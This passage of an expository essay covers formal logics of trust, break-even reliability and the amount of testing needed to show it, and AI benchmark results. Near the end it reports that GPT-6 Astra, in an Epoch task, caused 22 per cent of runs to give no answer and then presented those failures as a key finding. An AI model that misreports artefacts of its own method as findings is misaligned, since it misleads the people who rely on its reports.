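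These beliefs allow no exceptions, so an inspector who knows that the detector sometimes errs cannot hold them. Amgoud and Demolombe therefore also let the link between a report and the truth hold only to a degree, as when it rains in London "almost every day". But then completeness no longer justifies inferring from silence that a part is sound. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 parts have flaws and the detector classifies 90 per cent of each kind correctly. Its completeness is high, because it sounds the alarm for 810 of the 900 flawed parts. But it stays silent on the other 90 and on 90 sound parts, so only half the parts that raise no alarm are sound.

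### Believing that an action will achieve a goal

Not all trust concerns information. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, with Castelfranchi among them, define trust in an action. A truster trusts a trustee to do an action in order to achieve a goal if the truster has the goal and believes that the trustee has the capability, the power and the intention. They express these four notions in existing logics of preference and action:

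- The truster has the *goal* if she prefers futures in which it eventually comes true.
- The trustee has the *capability* if it is possible for it to do the action.
- It has the *power* if the goal is true after every possible performance of the action.
- It has the *intention* if it prefers to do the action now.

A detector has no preferences, so the inspector would be wrong to believe that it intends to scan a casting. Herzig's later and simpler logic, in *A minimal logic of trust*, replaces intention with willingness, meaning that the trustee attempts to change certain facts and does not attempt to change certain others. He counts algorithms among the possible trustees. A detector can meet this condition if an attempt is just a process it has started.

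The way the inspector describes the detector's action determines how reliable she must believe the detector is. If the action is *scanning the casting*, power requires that every possible scan lead to correct sorting, so she must believe the detector is infallible. If the action is *classifying the casting correctly*, power is trivial and capability requires only that a correct classification be possible, so the definition leaves out the chance of error. Herzig and colleagues mention a version in which the action need only make the goal more probable. This is a weak requirement, because even a detector that finds one crack in a hundred makes correct sorting more probable.

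They call the trust defined above *occurrent*, because it concerns an action here and now, and distinguish it from *dispositional* trust. For dispositional trust, the truster doesn't need to have the goal now, as long as she doesn't rule out having it one day, but she must believe that from now on the trustee will have the capability, the power and the intention whenever certain conditions hold. The visitor to the plant can therefore trust the detector dispositionally if he thinks he might someday need castings sorted. This fits the ordinary remark "I'd trust that machine" better than Castelfranchi and Falcone's original definition did. But hardly anyone can rule out every future need, so the goal requirement excludes very few people.

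Herzig and colleagues prove that dispositional trust becomes occurrent trust when the truster has the goal and believes that the conditions hold. For the detector, the conditions might be that the power is on, the casting is clean and the operator has selected automatic mode. If an inspector with dispositional trust wants casting 12 sorted and believes that these conditions hold, she trusts the detector to sort it. Her beliefs need not be true, so she still trusts the detector even if there is sand on the casting that she has not noticed.

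Herzig and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions may also be impossible to meet together. For example, the detector might have power only when the furnace circuit is live, but read correctly only when the furnace is off and there is no electrical noise. If the furnace runs whenever its circuit is live, the detector can never do its job, yet the inspector can still trust it dispositionally. Herzig and colleagues suggest requiring the truster to also consider it possible for the goal and all the conditions to hold at once.

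Herzig also distinguishes mistrust from distrust, which ordinary English hardly does. Mistrust is a lack of information about the trustee and leads people to look for more. Distrust is a belief that the trustee will act badly and leads people to avoid it. This distinction would be useful for telling an untested detector from one with a bad record, but his formulas do not quite capture it. The formula for distrust requires the truster to believe that the trustee *could* achieve the goal but is unwilling, which excludes a detector that is simply bad at finding cracks. The formula for mistrust requires only that the truster have the goal and not believe that the trustee will achieve it, so it applies both to an inspector who has seen the detector miss fifty cracks and to one who has just unpacked it.

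A logic with degrees of belief can do better here. *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust* (Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini, 2009) distinguishes plausible from certain belief and compares degrees of trust, but it does not use probabilities.

### Trust as an expected probability

Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, quantify Castelfranchi and Falcone's beliefs about competence and disposition. They model people and machines as players in a game that moves from state to state with given probabilities. A player cannot fully observe the current state, so it assigns a probability to each state the game might be in. The degree of trust is the average of the trustee's chances of success in those states, weighted by the probability the truster assigns to each.

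Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the detector is correctly calibrated and a 0.2 probability that it has drifted. It can run a thorough scan or a quick one, and we can treat each choice as an intention. The chances of a correct classification are:

| | Thorough scan | Quick scan |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Drifted | 0.60 | 0.50 |

*Competence trust* uses the best intention available to the trustee in each state. Here the thorough scan is always best, so the inspector's competence trust is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 0.88. *Disposition trust* uses the worst intention the trustee might adopt. If the detector might run the quick scan, her disposition trust is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.50, or 0.78. If she knows it always runs the thorough scan, her disposition trust is also 0.88.

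Disposition trust is therefore cautious. If the detector runs the quick scan on only one casting in a hundred, the figure is still 0.78, even though its average success rate is almost 0.88. The caution is sensible if someone might exploit the quick scan's weakness, but it underrates a machine that chooses its scan at random.

The inspector updates her trust by Bayes' theorem as she learns more. Suppose she gives the detector a test piece, and it runs a thorough scan and gets the answer wrong. A drifted detector makes this mistake with probability 0.40 and a calibrated one with probability 0.05, so the probability that it has drifted rises from 0.2 to two thirds. Her competence trust falls from 0.88 to about 0.72. Unlike Singh's rules for skepticism and faith, the calculation determines how much trust she should lose, but it depends on her starting figures for both kinds of detector, and her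 trust will be wrong if they are. Huang and Kwiatkowska describe trust above an appropriate level as overtrust, and show how to check for it by comparing a person's trust with an agency's rating of the trustee.

Huang and Kwiatkowska also define two operators for dependence. *Strong dependence* at level *q* holds if the truster has disposition trust of at least *q* in the trustee and does not believe with probability at least *q* that the goal will come about anyway. If the level is 0.85 and the detector always runs the thorough scan, the inspector strongly depends on it for the forty parts she has no effort left to judge, but not for the other sixty, which she judges correctly 90 per cent of the time. If she judged those sixty correctly only 80 per cent of the time, she would strongly depend on the detector for them too. Their verbal description of strong dependence, as a belief that the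 goal is otherwise impossible, is much stricter than their formula.

The formula also makes trust part of strong dependence. After the failed test, the inspector's trust is only 0.72, so at the 0.85 level she no longer strongly depends on the detector, even for the forty parts she still has no other way to sort. The definition therefore does not cover someone who badly needs a machine she does not trust, such as the student who used AI for mathematics at two in the morning.

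*Weak dependence* holds if the trustee gives the truster at least as good a chance of reaching the goal as she would have otherwise. This definition ignores effort. An inspector who is right 90 per cent of the time by eye does not weakly depend on a detector that is right 88 per cent of the time, even if using it would save her effort. Huang and Kwiatkowska say that one could extend their models with rewards, which could represent this saving.

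Their logic is meant for *model checking*, in which a program works out whether a formula is true at the start of a modelled system. An engineer could use this to find out whether an inspector will trust a detector too much after five good scans. But Huang and Kwiatkowska prove that the general problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can answer every such question about every model. In the extended *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019) explain that beliefs depend on the system's whole history, and because histories can grow without limit, there are infinitely many situations to consider.

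Huang and Kwiatkowska find three kinds of question that a program can always answer:

- questions about a fixed number of steps;
- questions about one agent's beliefs and trust over an unlimited time, as long as they don't ask for the *probability* that the agent will come to have that trust;
- some questions about how probable it is that an agent will eventually become certain, which a program can answer fairly quickly.

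The five-scan question is of the first kind. If the engineer instead asks whether the inspector is almost sure to eventually reach a trust of at least 0.85, the question fits none of the three kinds, even though it has the same form as one of Huang and Kwiatkowska's own examples. A program might still be able to answer it for a particular factory, but Huang and Kwiatkowska do not guarantee this.

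### Believing a reason and what it supports

Neither a probability nor a belief about competence shows what the inspector's trust is based on. *Support + Belief = Decision Trust* puts the reason into the trust relation itself. Write *r* ⇝ *c* for "*r* supports *c*", which means that *c* is true in the most likely situations in which *r* is true. Trust in a claim *c* for a reason *r* is then:

T*ᵣc* = B*r* ∧ B(*r* ⇝ *c*)

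The inspector trusts the claim that casting 12 has a flaw on the basis of the alarm if she believes that the alarm sounded and that an alarm supports the claim. Her reason can be anything the logic can state, including any of Lee and See's three grounds of performance, process and purpose. *Support + Belief = Decision Trust* argues that earlier approaches allow too few kinds of reason. Some consider only reputation, which can be faked. In 2017, false reviews made a restaurant that served fake food the top-rated one in London on Tripadvisor.

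Support is *non-monotonic*, which means that adding information can destroy it. An alarm may support there being a flaw, while an alarm *from a casting covered in sand* does not. To allow for this, the logic has to give up contraposition, the step from "*r* supports *c*" to "not-*c* supports not-*r*". Otherwise the inspector could reason as follows:

1. An alarm supports there being a flaw.
2. So, by contraposition, a sound casting supports there being no alarm.
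3. So a sound casting supports the weaker claim that there is no alarm or no sand.
4. So, by contraposition again, an alarm and sand together support there being a flaw.

The same argument would work with any other information in place of the sand, so nothing could undermine an alarm. The logic keeps the third step and rejects the second and fourth. This also seems right for the detector itself, since the share of its alarms that are correct is different from the share of sound castings on which it stays silent.

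A supported claim need not be true, so the inspector can trust the claim that the casting has a flaw without believing it. If the alarm supports there being a flaw, a colleague's examination supports there being none, and she believes both reasons, the logic allows her to trust each claim for its own reason. It prevents her only from trusting opposite claims for the same reason. To decide what to do with the casting, she needs to know what the alarm and the examination support together, which the separate judgements do not determine.

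Support has a further difficulty with large numbers. A reason that supports each of several claims supports all of them together, and nothing true can support a contradiction. *Support + Belief = Decision Trust* applies these rules to a lottery in which each ticket will probably lose but one must win. Since the tickets cannot all lose, we may not say of every ticket that it will most likely lose. The thousand castings that caused trouble for Singh's logic raise the same problem. The inspector would like to say that the fact that the detector is working supports its being right about each casting, and also its making at least one mistake. Together these would support a contradiction, so she has to give up one of these claims, although the detector is very likely to be right about any given casting and very likely to make at least one mistake. "Most likely" in this logic therefore does not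 mean "with high probability".

### Knowing that there is evidence

All these logics let the inspector trust the detector on the basis of a false belief. Genco (2024), in *A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust*, asks for more. To trust a program with a task, one must *know* that a justification exists for the claim that it does the task. Leaving out the details of his notation, the definition has this form:

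K(there is a justification *j* such that *j* : "the program does the task")

Here K means "the truster knows that", and the colon means that *j* justifies the claim after it. An inspector who knows that a testing laboratory has good evidence for the detector can trust it without seeing or understanding that evidence. But she cannot trust an excellent detector that is untested, because there is no evidence for her to know of.

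Genco compares justifications to evidence in court. A mathematical proof that a program works would be excellent evidence, but only if it is available and someone can understand it, so his logic does not assume that everything provable has a justification. If it did, the inspector could get a justification from a proof that nobody had found.

The inspector's trust in a program can also depend on how it is presented to her. Genco's example is someone who trusts software from its official website but not a pirated copy with the same code. In the factory, two detectors with different brand names might run identical software. If the inspector knows of evidence for one and doesn't know that the other is the same, she can trust the first and not the second. Her knowledge of what the first program does carries over to the second only once she knows that they are identical. This is a realistic account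 of how people with limited knowledge judge software.

The comparison with a court is in some tension with the formal system. Evidence in court can lead to a false verdict, and Genco accepts that justifications may be inconclusive. But the rules of his logic make justifications *factive*, meaning that any justified claim is true. An inspector can therefore trust the detector to classify every casting correctly only if it does so. The definition is easier to apply if the task allows for errors, such as classifying a casting correctly with a probability of at least 0.95. The inspector then has to know that there is evidence for that figure.

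Even so, under this definition nobody could trust a program with a task it does not do. Someone enthusiastic about a useless detector would only *think* they trust it. The definition therefore poorly describes the attitude psychologists study, because they want to explain why people trust machines too much. It works better as an account of when trust is warranted.

### Dependence, reliance and knowledge

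| Logic | Does it represent dependence? | What must the truster believe or know? |
|---|---|---|
| Liau | No | Nothing about reliability; trust is basic |
| Amgoud and Demolombe | No | Belief that reports and the truth go together |
| Herzig and colleagues | Only a goal and an action that achieves it | Belief in capability, power and intention |
| Huang and Kwiatkowska | Yes, strong and weak | Subjective probabilities of success |
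| *Support + Belief = Decision Trust* | Not in the formula | Belief in a reason and in what it supports |
| Genco | No | Knowledge that evidence exists |

Several of these works mention dependence but leave it out of their formulas. *Support + Belief = Decision Trust* describes trust as a "willingness to depend", but its definition contains only two beliefs. Herzig includes dependence as a component of trust and explains it as the trustee's action fulfilling the truster's goal. By that standard, an inspector with perfect eyesight and all day to sort three castings depends on the detector as much as one who could not manage without it. Huang and Kwiatkowska's operators, despite the problems with their definitions, are closer to what Castelfranchi and Falcone meant because they compare relying on the trustee with the alternative.

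Trust does not entail the act of relying in any of the six logics. In BIT, trust and a report together produce a belief, which the inspector may then use in planning or ignore. *Support + Belief = Decision Trust* comes somewhat closer, because it defines trusting a claim as being willing to accept it as true, but the inspector can be willing to accept that a part is sound and still not send it out. Huang and Kwiatkowska add a separate rule for the decision. In their main example, Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If she invests her money with him, he can turn the $15 into $40, and then either share it equally or keep everything. Alice might invest only if her trust in his willingness to share is at least 0.7, although her expected return exceeds the $10 she would have kept whenever the probability that he shares is above 0.5. The 0.7 threshold therefore reflects something besides the money, such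 as caution, and does not follow from her trust.

The largest disagreement is about knowledge. Herzig describes trust in Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory as believing without knowing, since the trustee may always let the truster down, while Genco holds that trust requires knowledge. An account of trust could accept both views, as long as the task in Genco's definition allows for some failures, because Herzig is writing about the single result and Genco about the evidence behind it. The inspector can know that there is good evidence for a success rate of 95 per cent without knowing whether the detector will be right about casting 12.

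### What the logics add to the psychology of trust

Herzig argues that trust relates a truster, a trustee, an action and a goal. His example is the French contact-tracing app TousAntiCovid, which he trusts to record his contacts of fifteen minutes or more and not to reveal his position to the police, but does not trust to give advice about vaccines. If someone asks him only how much he trusts the app, his answer will mix these together. Lee and See have the same concern when they ask how specific a person's trust is, but the logics make it easier to notice when a researcher has left out the action or the goal, because the formal relation is incomplete without them.

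The logics can also be used to check natural-sounding inferences, such as that the inspector should trust the detector if she believes that the manager trusts it. BIT has an optional axiom for this inference, *transferability*, which does not require her to trust the manager. Under Demolombe's definitions, if the manager trusts the detector's validity, he believes that its alarms indicate flaws. The inspector can adopt this belief if she trusts his *competence* on that point, and not just his ability to run the plant. Trusting his competence here means believing that if he thinks the alarms indicate flaws, then they do.

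Longer chains need similar conditions. Demolombe (2024), in *Confiance dans l’information transmise par une séquence d’agents*, considers a person who receives information that has passed through several agents. The receiver may know only the last agent, all of them, or one who can vouch for the others. Suppose the inspector's colleague tells her that casting 12 has a flaw, which he learned from the detector. If she knows only him, she must trust the validity of what he reports about castings. If she also knows the detector, she can instead trust him to report its alarms correctly and trust the alarms herself. If he vouches for the detector, she must trust what he reports about detectors. A designer can use these conditions to work out which people in a chain need evidence about the machine, and what that evidence should show.

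Formal work explains less about how people come to trust a machine and how they change their minds. Leturc and Bonnet, in *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity*, separate reasoning about trust from assessing it. Researchers often assess trust by combining the testimony of many agents. Some formal work connects reasoning and assessment. Huang and Kwiatkowska's model revises trust after each observation, and *Trusting the messenger because of the message* presents a framework in which the quality of information affects the truster's opinion of its source. The framework divides this effect between the source's competence and its sincerity. A detector can't be insincere, so an error could count only against its competence.

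These logics are methods for an intelligent agent to revise its trust, and people may not follow them. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, unreliable alarms led students to ignore the all-clear signals too, but unreliable all-clear signals did not lead them to ignore the alarms. The students behaved as if symmetric trust held in only one direction, which none of these logics would have predicted.

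## How reliable is reliable enough, and how much testing shows it

In Huang and Kwiatkowska's example, Alice invests with Bob only if her trust in him is at least 0.7, although her financial break-even point is 0.5. Above that point, investing has a better expected return than keeping the money. The inspector can calculate a similar break-even point for her detector if she can assign values to its errors and to the alternatives to using it.

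### Break-even reliability

Let *p* now be the probability that the detector classifies a part correctly, and *q* the probability that the inspector does so by eye. Let *c* be the effort of judging a part, and *L* the cost of an error in the same units. If she relies on the detector, she pays only for its errors, which cost (1 − *p*)*L* per part on average. If she judges the part herself, she pays for her own errors and for the effort, which comes to *c* + (1 − *q*)*L*. Relying is cheaper when

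(1 − *p*)*L* < *c* + (1 − *q*)*L*

or, more simply, when

*p* > *q* − *c*/*L*

An inspector who judges parts by eye is right about 90 per cent of them, and each judgement takes one unit of effort. If an error is as bad as spending 20 units of effort, the break-even reliability is 0.90 − 1/20, or 0.85. She then does better to rely on a detector that is slightly less accurate than she is, provided it is right more than 85 per cent of the time, because it saves her effort. If an error is as bad as spending 1,000 units, the effort saved hardly matters, and the detector has to be right 89.9 per cent of the time. For paper clips, where an error might be only as bad as spending one unit, the break-even reliability is negative, so judging them by eye is not worth the effort however bad the detector is.

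A threshold of 89.9 per cent is usually far too low for brake parts. At that level, the detector's errors cost 101 units per part, the same as the inspector's own judgement. But if she can send a part to a laboratory that never makes a mistake, at a cost of one unit, relying on the detector is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*) × 1,000 is less than 1, so *p* has to exceed 0.999. Matching a human expert is therefore the right standard for a machine only if the expert is the best alternative.

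More generally, if *A* is the expected cost of the best alternative, relying is cheaper when

*p* > 1 − *A*/*L*

Dependence affects the decision through *A*. Suppose the laboratory is closed, the inspector has no effort left for the last forty parts, and each part she leaves unsorted costs her 8 units in late deliveries. If an error costs 20, the break-even reliability is 1 − 8/20, or 0.6. Her need for the detector lowers the reliability it must have without making it more reliable, so it can be reasonable to rely on a machine one does not trust.

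The formula weighs average costs, so it leaves out Castelfranchi and Falcone's limit on acceptable damage. It also assumes that both kinds of error cost the same, which is rarely true of an alarm. Suppose that passing a flawed part costs 100 units and scrapping a sound one costs 5. If *v* is the probability that a part has a flaw, scrapping it is cheaper on average when 5(1 − *v*) is less than 100*v*, that is, when *v* is above about 0.048. In the earlier example of 1,000 parts, about half of the detector's alarms were correct. That is about ten times the required probability, so the inspector should scrap those parts if she cannot examine them further. When the detector gave no alarm, the probability of a flaw was about 0.012, so she should pass the part.

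### Believed and actual reliability

Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, use almost the same rule to predict when a person will accept a robot's decision. The person expects the robot to meet some standard, such as finishing a task at a reasonable cost. Accepting its decision has a utility of *U*₊ if the robot meets the standard and *U*₋ if it does not, while refusing costs *C*. If *P* is the person's probability that the robot will meet the standard, she accepts when

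*P* × *U*₊ + (1 − *P*) × *U*₋ > −*C*

If success is worth 0 and failure −*L*, this reduces to *P* > 1 − *C*/*L*, which is the inspector's rule with refusal as the alternative. But *P* reflects what the person believes, which may differ from *p*, the machine's actual performance. Like Huang and Kwiatkowska's degree of trust, *P* is a weighted average, here taken over the ways she thinks the robot might work.

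Zahedi and colleagues call trust appropriate when the believed and actual chances are equal. Deciding correctly whether to rely on a machine requires only that both fall on the same side of the break-even reliability. If break-even is 85 per cent, an inspector who thinks a detector is right 99 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 90 per cent, trusts it too much but still decides correctly. Another inspector who estimates 86 per cent when the true figure is 84 per cent is almost perfectly calibrated but decides wrongly. Her mistake costs only 0.2 units per part if an error costs 20. The first inspector's overconfidence will do harm if she uses the detector on parts whose failure costs more.

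To test the framework, Zahedi and colleagues had 123 people fill in a trust questionnaire before and after watching a video of a robot at work. In one scenario, the robot had to lift a heavy block, and participants knew it had an even chance of being able to. Trust rose among those who saw it succeed and fell among those who saw it fail. In another, the robot was supposed to put a purple block in a bowl in the easiest way, but it dug one out from under two red blocks when another was within easy reach. Overall trust still rose, apparently because the robot had done the job. These results suggest that people's trust follows their beliefs about success fairly closely, but a questionnaire cannot show whether people start accepting a decision at the point set by the formula.

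### Checking, and errors in common

The inspector can also use the detector and check its work by judging every part herself. Suppose the laboratory, which doesn't have time to test every part, settles each disagreement at a cost of 5 units. Each part then costs her 1 unit for her effort, plus 5 if she and the detector disagree or *L* if both are wrong. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, then out of every 100 parts, on average, they are both wrong on 1 and disagree on 18.

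But their errors may not be independent, because a faint crack is hard for both the sensor and the eye. Suppose they are both wrong about five parts in 100. They then disagree about only ten. The average costs per part are:

| Cost of an error | Rely without checking | Judge alone | Check, independent errors | Check, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 101 | 11.9 | 51.5 |

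If errors cost 20, checking is not worthwhile. If they cost 1,000, checking is much cheaper than relying on either judgement alone, but more than four times as expensive when errors are shared as when they are independent. The inspector could easily miss this difference, because shared errors produce fewer disagreements, which she might take as a sign that the detector was doing well.

The evidence a user should ask for also depends on whether anyone checks the machine's work. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares two uses of the same piece of AI-written code. If a developer reads the code before accepting it, the main questions are whether it works and fits the surrounding program. If the agent adds it without review, the developer also needs to know how serious a failure would be, how soon anyone would notice it, and whether the agent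 will behave consistently next time. The argument is conceptual and has no data, but the table supports it. At 90 per cent reliability, the cost per part is 100 units without a check and about 12 with a good one.

### What a run of successes shows

The inspector still has to find out what *p* is. She can do so by giving the detector castings whose condition the laboratory has already established. Suppose it gets *n* of them right in a row. If its true reliability were *p*₀ or lower, and the trials were independent, the chance of this would be at most *p*₀ to the power *n*. To be 95 per cent confident that the detector is better than *p*₀, she needs this chance to be no more than 0.05, so

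*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *p*₀

When *p*₀ is close to 1, this is about 3 divided by the error rate she can accept. The break-even points require these tests:

| Cost of an error | Best alternative | Break-even reliability | Trials without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Judge by eye | 0.85 | 19 |
| 1,000 | Judge by eye | 0.899 | 29 |
| 20 | Hold back at a cost of 1 | 0.95 | 59 |
| 1,000 | Hold back at a cost of 1 | 0.999 | 2,995 |

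She could run 19 trials in a morning, but 2,995 would take weeks, plus the time to prepare the castings. Allowing one error raises the number of trials she needs to 30 for the lowest threshold and about 4,740 for the highest.

A detector also must be much better than the threshold to have a good chance of passing. One that errs once in 2,000 castings makes half as many errors as the 0.999 threshold allows, but it has only about a 22 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 trials without an error. A failed test therefore does not show that a detector is below the threshold.

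The formula also assumes that the inspector sees every test. A detector with a true reliability of 0.85 has about a 4.6 per cent chance of getting 19 castings right in a row. If the maker runs twenty such tests, the chance that at least one is free of errors is about 61 per cent. An inspector who sees only the successful test will think she has strong evidence when she has almost none. She needs to know how many tests the maker ran and how each came out.

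### Starting from what one already believes

A confidence of 95 per cent does not mean that the detector is above the threshold with a probability of 95 per cent. It means that a detector at or below the threshold would pass the test at most one time in twenty. To get a probability for the detector itself, the inspector needs Bayes' theorem and a view of how reliable it was likely to be before the test. If she begins by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after *n* correct results and no errors

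probability that *p* exceeds *p*₀ = 1 − *p*₀ⁿ⁺¹

By this formula, she reaches a probability of 95 per cent after 18 trials if the threshold is 0.85 and after 2,994 if it is 0.999, one trial fewer in each case than before.

She does not need that much certainty to decide, however. The expected loss from relying on the detector depends only on her average estimate of *p*, which after *n* trials without an error is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This rises above 0.85 after five trials and above 0.999 after 999. If she has to choose now, she can reasonably start relying on the detector long before she is 95 per cent sure that it is good enough. Further tests may still be worthwhile if she will be using it for years, since she would then bear the consequences of a wrong choice many times.

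These low numbers depend on her starting with almost no information about the machine, and she will usually have more. Suppose the maker's previous model got 97 castings right and 3 wrong, and she counts those as trials of the new model. Her average estimate is then about 0.96 before she tests the new one, which is enough for the 0.85 threshold. But the old model's three errors also count against the new one, so to get above 0.999 she needs about 3,900 further trials without an error, more than she would need without the earlier record.

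The inspector may also have only a summary of someone else's opinion. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who is not certain of his claim about a system's reliability. Suppose an expert tells the inspector only that he is 95 per cent sure the detector's reliability exceeds 0.999. In the worst case, there is a 5 per cent chance that the detector always fails, and a 95 per cent chance that it fails once in 1,000 castings. The probability of an error is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5 per cent, which is about fifty times what a 0.999 threshold allows. The expert's doubt contributes far more to this probability than the failure rate he is nearly sure of. To meet the threshold even in the worst case, he could claim a reliability of 0.9995 and be 99.95 per cent sure of it.

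A clean record also gives only limited assurance that a long run of future results will all be correct. If the inspector initially treats every value of *p* as equally likely, and the detector gets *n* castings right, the probability that it gets all of the next *m* right is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 2,995 clean trials, the chance that the next 100 results are all correct is about 97 per cent, but the chance that the next 2,995 are all correct is only about a half.

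### Aircraft and cars

Some systems need to be so reliable that nobody could test them for long enough to show that they are. A common requirement for flight-control software is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same reasoning as before, 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once, day and night, would still take more than three centuries.

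Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of such software. They also reject two ways of shortening the test. Reliability growth models predict the future failure rate from its decline as programmers find and correct faults, but Butler and Finelli show that these models also need too much testing. The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, hoping that the versions will rarely fail together. But if the versions share errors, as the inspector and the detector may, running several gives much less protection than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Showing that failures are independent at such low rates would itself take an impractical amount of testing.

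Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the requirements for the most critical software are often at or beyond the limits of what is currently possible, more often because they are hard to demonstrate than because they are hard to meet. A program might therefore be as reliable as it needs to be without anyone being able to show it. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood similarly calls the levels of reliability that one can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

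Safety standards have not fully resolved this problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level, yet another part of the standard states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. The standard therefore recommends statistical testing most strongly at the level where passing a test provides the smallest share of the evidence a user needs.

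Measuring software reliability can be worthwhile. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, but unlikely to be practical in all cases. Because a standard has to cover all cases, it will probably not require such a measurement, and an engineer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Measurement is practical for the flaw detector, because even its highest threshold requires only thousands of trials, and a foundry can supply that many castings.

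Self-driving cars fall between the detector and the flight-control system. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation started from the death rate on American roads, roughly 1.09 per 100 million miles. They calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so a similar test for injuries would take only about 4 million miles.

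A large commercial fleet can cover such distances, but its developers will probably have changed the software many times along the way. They may never have enough miles if they count only those since the last update, and counting all of them assumes that no update has made the cars worse. Developers can estimate injury rates sooner than death rates, but a car that avoids ordinary collisions might still handle the rare and deadly ones badly.

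### Averages and particular cases

Suppose that in a batch of 700 flawed castings, 600 have surface cracks and 100 have internal voids. A detector finds 594 of the cracks, or 99 per cent, but only 50 of the voids, or 50 per cent. Overall, it finds 644 of the 700 flaws, or 92 per cent. An inspector who needs to find at least 85 per cent of each kind of flaw should rely on this detector for cracks but not for voids. If she knew only the overall figure, she might rely on it for both.

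The average can also change while the detector stays the same. If a new mould causes more voids, so that cracks and voids are equally common, the detector will find 99 per cent of one and 50 per cent of the other, or 74.5 per cent overall. A careful test from last year would have given her the correct average for a mix of flaws that the foundry no longer produces.

The average rate is the right figure for the inspector's decision if she cannot tell in advance which castings might have voids, the mix stays the same, and a missed void does as much damage as a missed crack. The separate rates become useful when she can treat some castings differently, for instance by sending every casting from the new mould to the laboratory, or when a missed void does more damage than a missed crack.

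Testing the detector on each kind of flaw separately takes longer. To show a reliability above 0.85 on voids, she needs 19 castings with voids. If only one flawed casting in seven has a void, she will have to go through about 133 flawed castings to find them, and if only one casting in ten has any flaw, about 1,330 castings in all. For a threshold of 0.999, she would have to go through about 210,000. She can save time by collecting or making castings with voids, but she then has to ask whether the artificial voids are as hard to find as natural ones.

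The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) asks developers to make their claims explicit, because no system can be "dependable in all respects and under all conditions". A useful claim about the detector would name the type of flaw, the alloy and the condition of the casting's surface. It should also give the number of trials for each, because "99 per cent on cracks" could come from tests on 600 castings or from an engineer's guess.

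### Test scores and real work

The same problem affects anyone who chooses an AI model by its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Lee broke the scores down by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on software engineering. A programmer who went by the overall score would have chosen Astra, the model that scored lower on software engineering.

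Even a score for the right field may not predict how well a model does a job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that benchmarks tend to include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. Epoch AI also gives models tasks from its own work and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on such tasks, and none met that standard, not even the two with the highest scores on the index.

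In an earlier test, from October 2026, Hong and colleagues found that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the items on the graders' lists on average. This figure is a share of items met, not a probability of success, so one cannot compare it directly with a break-even reliability. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A reader who accepted the report because most of it was sound would also have accepted its main mistake.

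The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes an even wider gap. On a benchmark of long office projects, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3 per cent of the tasks. If a report is usable only when everything in it is right, 3 per cent is the figure to compare with the threshold. If someone will correct the report anyway, the share of criteria met is more informative, though the effort of finding the errors also matters.

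A model can be much less reliable where errors do little harm and are easy to see. Epoch has partly automated making basic charts because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable one on the first attempt most of the time. That success rate would be too low for brake parts, but it is enough for charts because anyone can see that a chart is bad and ask for another.

The number of tasks also limits what such tests can show. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the October test had 11 tasks. If a model had done all 11 perfectly, and the tasks had been independent trials of the same kind of work, the result would have shown only that its reliability was above 0.76, with 95 per cent confidence. By November, both of the leading models had newer versions. As with self-driving cars, users often have to decide whether to rely on a system when part of its record comes from an earlier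 version.

A model can also be more useful if it sometimes declines to answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of factual questions it answered correctly. But on the questions it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59 per cent of the time instead of declining to answer. For GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model from the same company, the figure was 55 per cent.

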